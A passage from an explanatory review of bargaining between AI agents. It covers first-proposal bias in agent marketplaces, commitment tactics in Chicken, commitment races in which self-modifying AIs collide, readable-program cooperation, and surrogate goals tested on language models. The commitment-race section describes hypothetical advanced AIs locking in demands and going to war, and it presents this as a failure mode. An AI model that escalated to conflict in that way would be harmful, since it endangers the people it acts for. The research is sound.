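Order mattered far more when several sellers competed for one buyer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that Microsoft built to study trade between agents. Assistant agents represented customers who wanted certain dishes or building services, and other agents represented restaurants and contractors. Each assistant searched for businesses, asked about prices and facilities, received proposals and paid for one. Its instructions were to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

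All the models tested favoured the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

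The same bias did not appear when options arrived together. When search results listed three identical businesses in different orders, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Only the small model Qwen3-4B favored one position, the third. The stronger models could evidently consider several options at once, so their main error seems to have been paying before the other proposals arrived.

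The researchers describe the result as an advantage for speed over quality, but the ratio doesn't show how much better a later proposal would have to be to win. If all the proposals are equally good, a customer loses nothing by taking the first. Some indirect evidence suggests that haste hurt customers. When assistants got 100 search results instead of three, their customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists led assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose poor proposals sometimes arrived first, but they did not test this explanation separately.

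Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly examined the order of a list rather than the order of arrival. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between New York hotels and repeated each choice with the options swapped. Five models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, picked the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, passed the test, although some still leaned slightly towards one position.

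Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found that shopping models chose the first option too often, in tests mostly on older models such as GPT-4o. They point out that this bias is easy to miss, because a model that always picks the first of two products will seem indifferent, choosing each half the time, if the experimenter keeps swapping their positions. They measure such effects in money, by raising the favoured product's price until the model chooses it only half the time. The platform controls the order of the list, so it can sell this advantage to sellers.

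Neither study shows whether newer models still accept the first proposal that arrives, which is the problem Microsoft found. An agent comparing two hotels on one page doesn't have to wait for offers, and Sonnet 4.5 handled lists well but accepted early proposals almost automatically. A marketplace could avoid the problem by collecting proposals for a minute and showing them to the buyer all at once.

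### Does capability buy speed?

If buyers do take the first proposal, a seller needs to respond quickly, and stronger models are often slower. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than Gemini 2.5 Pro to assist people in a bargaining game with 60-second turns. Pro did slightly better in simulations but took more than 40 seconds to respond, while Flash took 10.55 seconds on average.

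Liang and Xu found that flagship models needed 3.25 rounds to agree, compared with 2.75 for the weakest tier. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason reduced the number of rounds without changing how the two sides divided the surplus. But longer reasoning normally makes each reply slower, so an agent could finish in fewer rounds and still take more time.

Video games offer more direct evidence of how slowness hurts performance, though they involve no bargaining. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a faster model built to make decisions instead of writing text. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the game paused for each response. Pausing removes the penalty for slow thinking, because nothing changes while the model works. In *Beyond Scaling* (2026), models that had dominated games with unlimited time lost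 their lead under a real-time clock. *ROAR* (2026) found that two small models, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-4 E4B, kept or slightly improved their scores in competitive shooting games when the clock was running. This doesn't necessarily mean they played better, because their stronger opponents played worse.

Whether speed or quality wins in a market depends largely on how long buyers wait. For example, one seller's strong agent might take 20 seconds to find a deal worth 60 to the buyer, while another seller's weaker agent offers a deal worth 50 after 5 seconds. A buyer that accepts the first good proposal chooses the weaker agent, while one that waits 30 seconds chooses the stronger agent and gains if the delay reduces the deal's value by less than 10.

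A well-funded seller may not have to choose between speed and quality. It could have a small model send an acceptable first proposal within seconds while a stronger model prepares a better one, or it could work out standard offers before any buyer asks. *The World Won't Wait* recommends a similar division for agents in games, where slow deliberation runs separately from fast action.

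## How can tying your own hands win a bargain, and how does it go wrong?

Stackelberg's leader gains from moving first only because it can't change its output afterwards. Thomas Schelling built an account of bargaining on that kind of inability in a 1956 essay, which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled that he had the idea in graduate school, then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

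### Giving up options

In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this but would take $16,000 if he had to. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Once the seller sees the contract, he can take $16,000 or keep the house.

The seller can undermine the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party has a reason to accept, because otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. An AI agent that deposits its user's money with an escrow service would have the same problem if the service accepted such deals. Schelling imagined specialist firms that would hold these contracts and whose business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

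Someone who burns their bridges has nobody to renegotiate the commitment with. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop leaves the other driver with what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid the crash. Using a delegate can also make a commitment binding, either because nobody can change the delegate's orders in time or because the delegate's incentives differ from those of the person they act for. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a motorist can, because it has to consider all its later claims.

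Staking your reputation on a demand works when concessions are visible. Union leaders who persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for less than $2 an hour may lose their posts if they accept $1.60, and the employer knows it. The employer can respond by keeping the talks secret, or by adding fringe benefits so that nobody can compare the result with the original demand. A party can also gain by cutting off communication, because it then can't learn of the other side's commitment. The other side has to hold back, provided it knows that its messages aren't getting through.

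All these devices depend on the other side seeing them, and an agent can't verify another agent's message about its user's limit unless it can read that agent's program. Argument can also undo a commitment. Schelling advises showing an opponent that a small concession is consistent with what it promised. He also thought commitments were more convincing when they rested on a principle. A demand for $2.07½ an hour looks less arbitrary when that figure comes from a cost-of-living increase. A language model that reconsiders its limit whenever it hears a good reason would have trouble keeping a commitment, whether or not it rested on a principle.

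### A game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. In the bargaining version, two agents can each insist on the better terms or yield. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A insists | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

The agents can't both yield in equilibrium, because either could get 5 instead of 3 by insisting. They also can't both insist, because either could get 1 instead of −10 by yielding. That leaves two equilibria without randomisation, one in which A insists and B yields, and one with the roles reversed. Nothing in the payoffs favours one over the other.

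There is also an equilibrium in which both agents randomise between insisting and yielding. If B insists with probability p, A expects 3 − 2p from yielding and 5 − 15p from insisting. These are equal when p is 2/13, or about 15%. Each agent then expects about 2.7, and both insist about 2% of the time.

Suppose A visibly commits to insisting before B chooses. B now gets 1 if it yields and −10 if it doesn't, so it yields, and A gets 5. A has nearly doubled its expected payoff by giving up one of its own options.

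The commitment has to reach B before B makes its own. Suppose A must decide whether to commit without knowing if B already has. If B hasn't, it will see A's commitment and yield. If it has, both are stuck and get −10. Assume the payoffs are those of the original game, with "commit" in place of "insist", so an agent that holds back gets 3 if the other also holds back and 1 if the other has committed. A then does better by committing only if the chance that B has already committed is below 2/13. In Schelling's version, people bargain by letter, and each signs a binding offer before the other's arrives.

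### When it hurts to see ahead

Now suppose B can predict A's choice perfectly, and A knows this. If A insists, B will foresee it and yield. If A yields, B will foresee that and insist. A therefore insists and gets 5, and B, the better forecaster, gets 1. The political scientist Steven Brams named this the paradox of omniscience. There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. According to *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, in six of these games, including Chicken, one player's omniscience guarantees the other player's best outcome, as long as the other player knows about it. In two more, it keeps the players from an outcome they would both prefer.

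Insisting can be A's better choice even if B's foresight is imperfect. Suppose B forecasts A's move correctly with probability a and always plays its best reply to the forecast. A then expects 15a − 10 from insisting and 3 − 2a from yielding, so insisting is better if B is right more than about 76% of the time.

Foresight would be valuable to B if A didn't know about it. If A randomised as in the equilibrium above, B would see its choice coming and average about 4.4, compared with 1 when A knows about B's foresight. This counts against the idea that capability always helps, because developers usually advertise how capable their models are.

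A capable agent B that can forecast A's choice can still adopt a policy of not yielding, whatever it foresees. If A learns of the policy before choosing, A should yield. *Game theory and omniscience* argues, against Brams, that the paradox of foresight making B vulnerable has no resolution in normal games. The policy doesn't refute that, because it changes the game by having B give up the use of its forecast.

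The policy also does badly against an opponent that can't yield, such as a simple script with a fixed demand. Suppose B would get 1 from every opponent if it kept adapting to forecasts, but with the new policy gets 5 from opponents that adapt and −10 from scripts. The new policy does better on average only if scripts make up less than 4/15 of B's opponents, or about 27%. A crude agent may therefore do well against a sophisticated one because it is crude. Schelling observed that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. A model known for weighing every consequence would presumably have the same difficulty, though it might be better than a weak model at arranging proof that it can't back down.

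### When both sides commit

In Chicken, the better terms are fixed, but hagglers also choose how much to demand. The economist Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 that this can make breakdowns unavoidable even between rational bargainers. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, explains and varies Crawford's model. In the model, two agents announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each agent learns how much backing down would cost it, then decides whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other's demand leaves. If both stick, both get nothing.

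In Crawford's model, each agent learns only its own cost of backing down. The arithmetic is simpler in a version by Dutta, where both costs become public before the agents decide. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units. Each independently has a 30% chance of being stuck, because backing down would cost it more than all 100 units. Otherwise, it can back down at no cost.

If both demand 50, each gets 50. Suppose instead that B demands 50 and A demands 90. With 21% probability, A is stuck and B is free, so B takes the remaining 10 and A gets 90. With 70% probability, A is free and can get at least 50 by accepting B's terms. A's expected payoff is at least 0.21 × 90 + 0.7 × 50, or about 54, so A prefers to demand 90.

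B can reason the same way. If both demand 90, and a coin toss settles who gives in when both are free to, each expects only 45.5. Together they expect 91 of the 100 units, because in 9% of cases both are stuck and neither gets anything.

If a commitment device has less than a one-half chance of leaving A or B stuck, A is tempted to demand close to 100 units, because it gains up to 100 when it is stuck and B isn't. Dutta accordingly finds that every equilibrium carries a risk of disagreement if that chance is positive but below one half. Above one half, disagreement is still possible, but an efficient agreement can also be an equilibrium.

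Breakdowns disappear in another of Dutta's models, where both agents know in advance the penalty for backing down, and the penalty grows with the size of the concession. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, and each unit conceded carries a penalty of one more unit. If B expects A to demand 90, B can demand 54. B will certainly hold firm, because A's excessive demand leaves it only 10 units, and accepting them would bring a penalty of 44. A can accept 46, lose 44 to the penalty and keep 2, which is better than nothing.

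In this example, each side's equilibrium share lies between one third and two thirds. If A's penalty rises to three units for each unit conceded while B's stays at one, A gets between 60 and 80 percent. A bargainer gains by raising its own penalty for conceding, but only if its demand leaves the other side something worth accepting.

### A reputation for obstinacy

An agent can also benefit when the other side thinks it might never back down. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) adds obstinate types, which always insist on a fixed share, to Rubinstein's model of alternating offers. Each side is probably rational but may be obstinate. A rational player can imitate an obstinate one, because the other side can't tell their refusals apart. If both sides can make offers frequently, the order and timing of offers no longer matter once they have taken their positions. The talks become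 a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in.

Suppose A and B each insist on 60 of 100 units, so whoever gives in gets 40. Waiting an hour reduces the value of a deal by 5%, so a player that waits instead of accepting 40 loses about 2 units. A rational player will wait only if the chance that the other side gives in during that hour, multiplied by the 20 units it would gain, makes up for that loss. Each side must therefore give in at a rate of 10% an hour. As time passes without a concession, each looks more likely to be obstinate.

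The side with the weaker reputation has some catching up to do. If B thinks A has a 10% chance of being obstinate and A thinks B has a 5% chance, B gives in at the very start with this probability:

1 − 0.05 / 0.10 = 50%

If B doesn't give in at the start, A's estimate of the probability that B is obstinate rises to 10%, and the two begin waiting on equal terms. After about 23 hours, any rational player would have given in, so anyone still holding out is obstinate. A rational A expects 50 units and a rational B expects 40, with the other 10 lost to delay. How often B gives in at the start depends on the ratio of the two players' probabilities of being obstinate, so 1% for A and 0.5% for B would produce the same expected shares.

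Delay vanishes as obstinate types become very rare, if there are enough different kinds of them for the players to imitate. The shares then depend on patience again, as in Rubinstein's result for rapid offers, so a side that discounts the future half as fast as the other gets twice as much. In laboratory games based on the model, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, in *Bargaining and reputation*, found that participants did imitate obstinate types, but made more aggressive demands and held out longer than the theory predicts.

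One AI model may conduct thousands of negotiations, and its opponents may hear about several of them. Schelling thought that bargaining with many parties was an advantage, because a union that deals with many employers can say that a concession to one would damage its bargaining with the rest. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026), in *Reputational Spillovers*, reach a different conclusion for a player, C, that negotiates with A and B at the same time. In their model, C is either obstinate in both disputes or flexible in both, and everyone sees every concession.

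Suppose each dispute is again over 100 units, and the chance of being obstinate is 20% for A, 10% for C and 5% for B. If the negotiations were separate and private, a flexible C would expect 40 units from the dispute with A and 50 from the one with B, because B would give in at the start half the time. Linking the disputes reduces C's total from 90 to 80. If C gives in to either opponent, the other learns that C is flexible, so C has to give in to both. C therefore has more to lose by conceding, and B has to concede faster during the talks to keep C willing to concede at the rate equilibrium requires. B's reputation then grows quickly enough that B no longer needs to give in at the start, which was the only source of C's gain.

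The effect grows with the stakes in C's dispute with A. If that dispute is over 200 units, C gives in to both opponents immediately about 21% of the time, and B's expected payoff rises from 40 to about 44. C never benefits from the link, but it loses nothing if its reputation is at least as strong as both opponents'.

The disagreement with Schelling comes partly from different assumptions. In his example, the union is committed because conceding would hurt it in its other negotiations. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser start with a fixed chance that C is obstinate, so linking the negotiations can't create commitment. A developer that wants its agents to bargain hard could gain from publicity if every concession really does hurt it, but could lose from publicity if opponents are only guessing whether its agents are obstinate.

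### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worried about agents that can rewrite themselves. He focused on what he called consequentialists, agents that choose solely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He argued that such an agent will give in to a commitment it discovers if resisting would be worse for it, even if the other side made the commitment to exploit it. It will also make exploitative commitments whenever it expects them to work. So each agent wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to.

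If B can predict what A will commit to tomorrow, that commitment can influence B today, so "before" here doesn't mean earlier in time. The paradox of omniscience is a simple case of this, in which the agent that learns about the other is the one that adapts.

The race is dangerous because agents that commit early know little when they do. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AIs each resolve to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Years later they meet and go to war. The difference between the two rules can be small. Against the cautious user whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the units, Nash's solution gives the other side about 67 of 100 units, and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives it about 62. If that side insists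 on 67 and the cautious user insists on 38, they would fight over 5 units.

The argument assumes that commitments are easy to make and believable, which Kokotajlo finds plausible for software because an agent could alter its own code. It also assumes that the stakes are high enough, or reputation weak enough, that giving in once doesn't invite too many further demands. Finally, the agents must fit his narrow definition. Language models seem a poor match for it because they learn from people, who resent bullying and sometimes refuse unfair offers at their own expense, although further training could change that. Kokotajlo wasn't certain the problem was a big one and didn't predict disaster by default.

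Some discussions of the post suggest refusing unfair demands with a calculated probability. If B considers 50 of 100 units fair and A demands 60, B accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. A then expects slightly less than 50, so it gains nothing from its demand, however early it committed. B gets about 33 on average instead of 40, but removes A's incentive to make the demand. The rule also makes honest disagreements less likely to end in a fight. In the case of the two fairness rules, where the dispute is over 5 units, the cautious side would accept the demand for 67 about 93% of the time.

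Refusal lowers B's payoff more in Chicken. To keep A from gaining more than 3 by committing to insist, B has to insist too, slightly more than 13% of the time. If A commits anyway, B averages about −0.5, compared with 1 if it always yields. A might do this if it decided before learning about B's policy or never intended to respond to it. The refusal rule is itself a commitment, and it works best against opponents that haven't yet committed.

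A second reply is updateless reasoning. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from its original beliefs and follows it even when later information makes a different action look better. Discovering that A has committed to insisting doesn't by itself make such an agent yield. If A understands this, it has less reason to commit. But Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to race to do it. The quality of the policy also depends on the original beliefs. Two updateless agents that both started out confident that the other would yield could collide in Chicken and never reconsider.

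Conditional commitments are meant to prevent the collision. A might commit to yield if B has committed to yield, and to insist otherwise. B's best reply is to commit to yielding, and both get 3. This works only if B can verify A's rule and the two agree on what counts as yielding, and Kokotajlo's two AIs failed to meet the second condition.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally argued that a superintelligent agent could resist outside influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The revised post claims only that if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, the proposed solution could keep the overlap from becoming a disaster.

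### How language models play Chicken

Current models seem more inclined to yield than to race. GT-HarmBench, a benchmark from 2026, turned 2,009 high-stakes AI risk scenarios into six simple games, including Chicken. Fifteen models, including Claude 4.5 models and GPT-5, each played against a copy of themselves, choosing once for each side with no messages between the two. In Chicken, the pairs reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 80% of the time, presumably by both yielding. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, they reached it only 44% of the time.

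The 80% may not reflect unusual restraint, since two agents that randomise in equilibrium would both yield about 72% of the time with the payoffs in the worked example. If the models' choices on the two sides were independent, 80% would mean that each side yielded about 89% of the time. In the worked example, an opponent that knew this would earn about 3.4 by insisting, compared with 2.8 by yielding. The benchmark's payoffs may differ, so these figures are only a rough guide.

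Across all six games, the Claude 4.5 models most often reached the best combined outcome, followed by Llama 3.3 and GPT-5, while Google, Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok models tended to do worse. More generally capable models didn't always score higher. A high score may even be a bad sign for a user whose agent has to face a committed opponent, because a model that reliably yields to its own copy may also yield to that opponent.

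When the researchers stated the payoffs as numbers instead of telling a story, the models reached equilibria more often and the best combined outcome less often. In Chicken, that shift would mean more insisting, because both players yielding isn't an equilibrium. The researchers also tried five changes to the instructions, which raised the rate of best combined outcomes by 14 to 18 percentage points. One of these changes told the models that they had signed a contract with penalties for betrayal, though nobody could have enforced it.

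## What changes when agents can read each other's programs or sign binding contracts?

The commitments Schelling described work only if the other side can see them and has reason to think they will hold. People usually need a court, a deposit or a reputation to make a commitment credible. Software agents may have another way to do this, because one program can read another's code and work out what it will do before either acts.

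### Cooperating with a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B each get one more point by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play once, both defect and get 2 points each, although both would prefer 3. In a program game, each user submits a program instead of an action, and each program can read the other's code before choosing an action.

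In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both users submit this program, the texts match and each user gets 3. If B's user instead submits a program that behaves differently, the texts don't match, so A's program defects and B's user gets at most 2. Neither user gains by switching, so the pair is an equilibrium even though the agents meet only once and have no reputation to protect. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the same rule appeared in papers as early as 1984.

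The rule is fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two developers who want to cooperate would have to agree on every character in advance. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

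### Checking behaviour instead of text

A program could simulate its opponent and copy its move, but when two such programs meet, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average at that probability. The last run cooperates and the earlier ones copy it, so both programs always cooperate, even if their developers wrote the code differently.

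An opponent that always defects gets 4 in 5% of games and 2 in the rest. Its average is 2.1, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperating is the best reply if the program's probability of cooperating outright is below one half. The method assumes that the opponent can't tell a simulation from the real game. If it could, it might cooperate only in the simulation.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that decide whether to cooperate by looking for proofs about their opponent. They can cooperate without having identical code, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. A simple version searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. This seems circular when the program faces a copy of itself, because each copy would have to prove that the other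 will find a proof.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves the circularity. It says that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can also prove the statement. Take the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By the theorem, the proof exists. Real programs can't search forever, but the same result holds if they can search through long enough proofs. A program with too little computing power might defect against a partner that would have cooperated, because it couldn't find the proof. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs that search for proofs can also cooperate with programs that simulate the other program, so developers don't all have to use the same method.

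Nobody can yet prove much about a large language model by reading its billions of parameters. An agent may know only which model family its opponent belongs to, or how that opponent answered some test questions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this partial knowledge by giving each program a set of probabilities about its opponent's code instead of the code itself. In the paper's simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population. These were small programs, so the results are weak evidence of how language models would use the same information.

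Transparency can also make bargaining harsher. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency might make aggressive commitments more credible. For example, if an agent's program demands 80 units whatever happens, the other agent can easily read it and see that the demand is fixed.

### Too many stable agreements

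In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a commitment folk theorem for two-player games. In their model, each player chooses a device that selects an action depending on the other player's device, and either player may decline to commit. Any feasible pair of average payoffs can then be an equilibrium, provided each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. Much as in Tennenholtz's argument, each device carries out its part of the agreement if the other does too, and otherwise holds the other player down to that guaranteed minimum.

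In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee itself 2 by defecting. The theorem therefore allows both to get 3, but it also allows A to cooperate every time while B defects half the time, which gives A an average of 2 and B an average of 3.5. In the game of Chicken, where yielding guarantees at least 1, the theorem allows 5 for A and 1 for B, or the reverse. It even allows an agreement to collide 15% of the time, which gives each player an average of 1.

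Binding agreements solve the problem of trust but leave the agents to bargain over which agreement to sign. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why this can be hard. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone expects both players to defect without a deal, so mutual cooperation is clearly better for both. In Chicken, the players could toss a coin to decide who yields, which would give each an average payoff of 3. But if each expects the other to yield without a deal, each expects a payoff of 5 and neither will agree to the coin toss. Even a player that doesn't expect the other to yield has a reason to claim that it does.

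### Revealing secrets on conditions

Readable programs could also help with private information, which Myerson and Satterthwaite showed must prevent some worthwhile trades. DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed in 2023 that each agent commit to disclosing its private information only if the other has made a suitable commitment too. They proved that this allows fully efficient outcomes to be equilibria under certain conditions.

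In the earlier example, a seller's cost is 0 or 50 and a buyer's value is 10 or 60. If the seller reveals a cost of 0, the buyer can offer just 1. The seller could instead commit to revealing its cost only to buyers that have committed to revealing their value and trading at the midpoint. If both sides make this kind of commitment, every worthwhile trade goes through, which is impossible when either side can lie.

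This arrangement suits some agents better than others. A seller with a cost of 0 earns an average of 17.5 at the midpoint prices, but could earn at least 25 by pretending to be a high-cost seller in a procedure that completed every worthwhile trade. It discloses its cost only because the buyer's program won't trade with sellers that don't disclose theirs. As with the folk theorem, many other divisions of the gains could also be stable.

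The method also needs information that the other side can check. A program may contain a price limit, but that doesn't prove the user entered their true limit. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents may make commitments in incompatible ways.

### Making conflict less harmful

If agents can't agree on how to divide the gains, they may still agree to make a failed negotiation less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that want the same desert, each of which lets a special commission decide whether to send an army to claim it. If both send armies, they go to war and each country loses 3. If only one does, that country gets 2 and the other 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

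The countries could instead tell both commissions to send only a political leader, and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions should then make the same choices as before, because they face the same payoffs, but a clash leaves each country with 1 instead of −3. If each commission would have claimed the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the chance of war would have been 1 in 16, so each country gains 0.25 on average. The countries don't need to know the chance of war to agree to the change, because neither can lose from it.

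Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every party at least as well off as in the original game, however they would have played it. Their argument assumes that the commissions will play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's instruction must also depend on the other giving the same one, or one country could send an army against the other's unprotected leader.

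A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. The user gives an agent an extra goal that the user doesn't care about, hoping that anyone who threatens the agent will target that goal instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the following year in a blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Baumann imagines someone who faces death threats and decides to care just as much about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm in diameter.

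*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements, so she can threaten to burn the money instead.

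Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and earn Alice $300, and the advertisements would do $1,000 of damage. Bob's agent gives in to 60% of threats, and Alice carries out the threat whenever the agent refuses.

| Alice's threat | Chance that the agent gives in | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the advertisements | 60% | $140 | $580 |
| Burn $100 | 60% | $140 | $180 |
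| Burn $100 | 61% | $144 | $183 |

If Bob's agent is equally likely to give in to either threat, Alice has no reason to prefer one, and Bob loses $400 less on average if she threatens to burn the money. Making the agent slightly more willing to give in to that threat costs Bob another $3 and gives Alice a reason to choose it. Bob still loses the market most of the time, because a surrogate goal prevents the damage from threats that fail but doesn't stop threats from working.

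### Will the threatener believe it?

Alice will switch targets only if she believes that Bob's agent really cares about the burned money. In a second post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that people usually infer what others value from what they do. Bob's agent could convince Alice by often spending money to stop people burning banknotes, but this would waste Bob's resources. It could avoid the waste by ignoring burning banknotes except when someone threatens to burn them, but then Alice would have little evidence that it cared. Once the agent has the surrogate goal, it also has a reason to hide it, since others can use it for extortion.

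Readable code would help here, because Alice could inspect the agent's goals directly. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) instead avoids relying on hidden goals by looking for safe Pareto improvements based on promises that others can check after the game, such as a promise not to use a certain weapon.

Private information causes another problem. Suppose Alice owns an advertising agency and can run the damaging campaign for $20, but Bob doesn't know this. Threatening to run the advertisements then earns her $172 on average. To make threatening to burn $100 equally attractive, Bob's agent would have to give in to that threat 68% of the time instead of 60%. If Bob wants to protect himself against threateners like her, he has to make his agent easier for everyone to extort.

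### Who goes first?

An agent might also lose by showing that it is willing to make conflict less harmful, because others could then demand more. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. If Alice expects Bob to bargain harder once he has nothing to fear from her advertisements, she has a reason to ignore the surrogate goal and threaten the original one.

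The order of decisions may therefore matter. If Bob's agent adopts the surrogate goal before deciding how firmly to bargain, it already cares about the burned money when it makes that decision, so it has a reason to be cautious. If Bob decides first, knowing that a failed threat will do no harm, he is free to be reckless. For this reason, the agenda warns that developers could lose the option of using surrogate goals by making other bargaining commitments too early.

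*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) suggests programs that protect whoever adopts them first. They make their usual demands, and look for a less harmful outcome only if those demands are incompatible and the other program will do the same. Suppose A demands 50% of something and B demands 80%, backed by a doomsday device. If both use these programs, they still make the same demands, but then fight without the device. If only one does, it acts exactly as it would have anyway.

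Under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to use a program like this. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers some of these assumptions doubtful or poorly understood. These include the assumptions that an agent can verify how the other program would have treated a different opponent, and that it doesn't expect nonparticipating opponents to bargain harder against it.

Agents willing to adopt a safe Pareto improvement may still disagree about which one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine actions per player, and found that letting the players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable. Payments also tended to make choosing between the improvements harder, because they can divide the gain in many ways.

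They also describe a method that needs an outside buyer. In the earlier game of Chicken, the two players' payoffs total −20 if they collide and 6 otherwise. The players could agree to write down their moves, avoid any real collision, and settle up in money as if they had played for real. If both write "insist", each ends up with −10, and the 26 units saved by avoiding the collision go to the outsider who bought a claim on them beforehand. If a buyer thinks there is a 2.4% chance of this, as in the equilibrium where both randomise, the claim is worth about 0.6 units. The players share that price whatever happens. The buyer has to estimate the odds, but the players don't have to agree on them.

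### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can treat a substitute threat as seriously as an ordinary one. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a substitute in which the threatener would burn the same amount of money. They sampled the model's decision 20 times for each version and compared how often it gave in.

Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples) or splitting the task into three separate requests. In the three-request method, the model first checked whether the message contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote that threat as an ordinary one, and finally decided how to respond to the rewritten version. Since the last request didn't mention burning money, the model couldn't refuse on the grounds that the threat was harmless.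 The three-request method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

The experiment fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so its results are a poor guide to current models. In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, and the researchers had to add instructions to prevent this. An agent that would leave a market because someone threatened to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas needs better judgement more than it needs a surrogate goal. The experiment also had no agent in Alice's role, so it can't show whether threateners would switch targets.

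### Contracts between language-model agents

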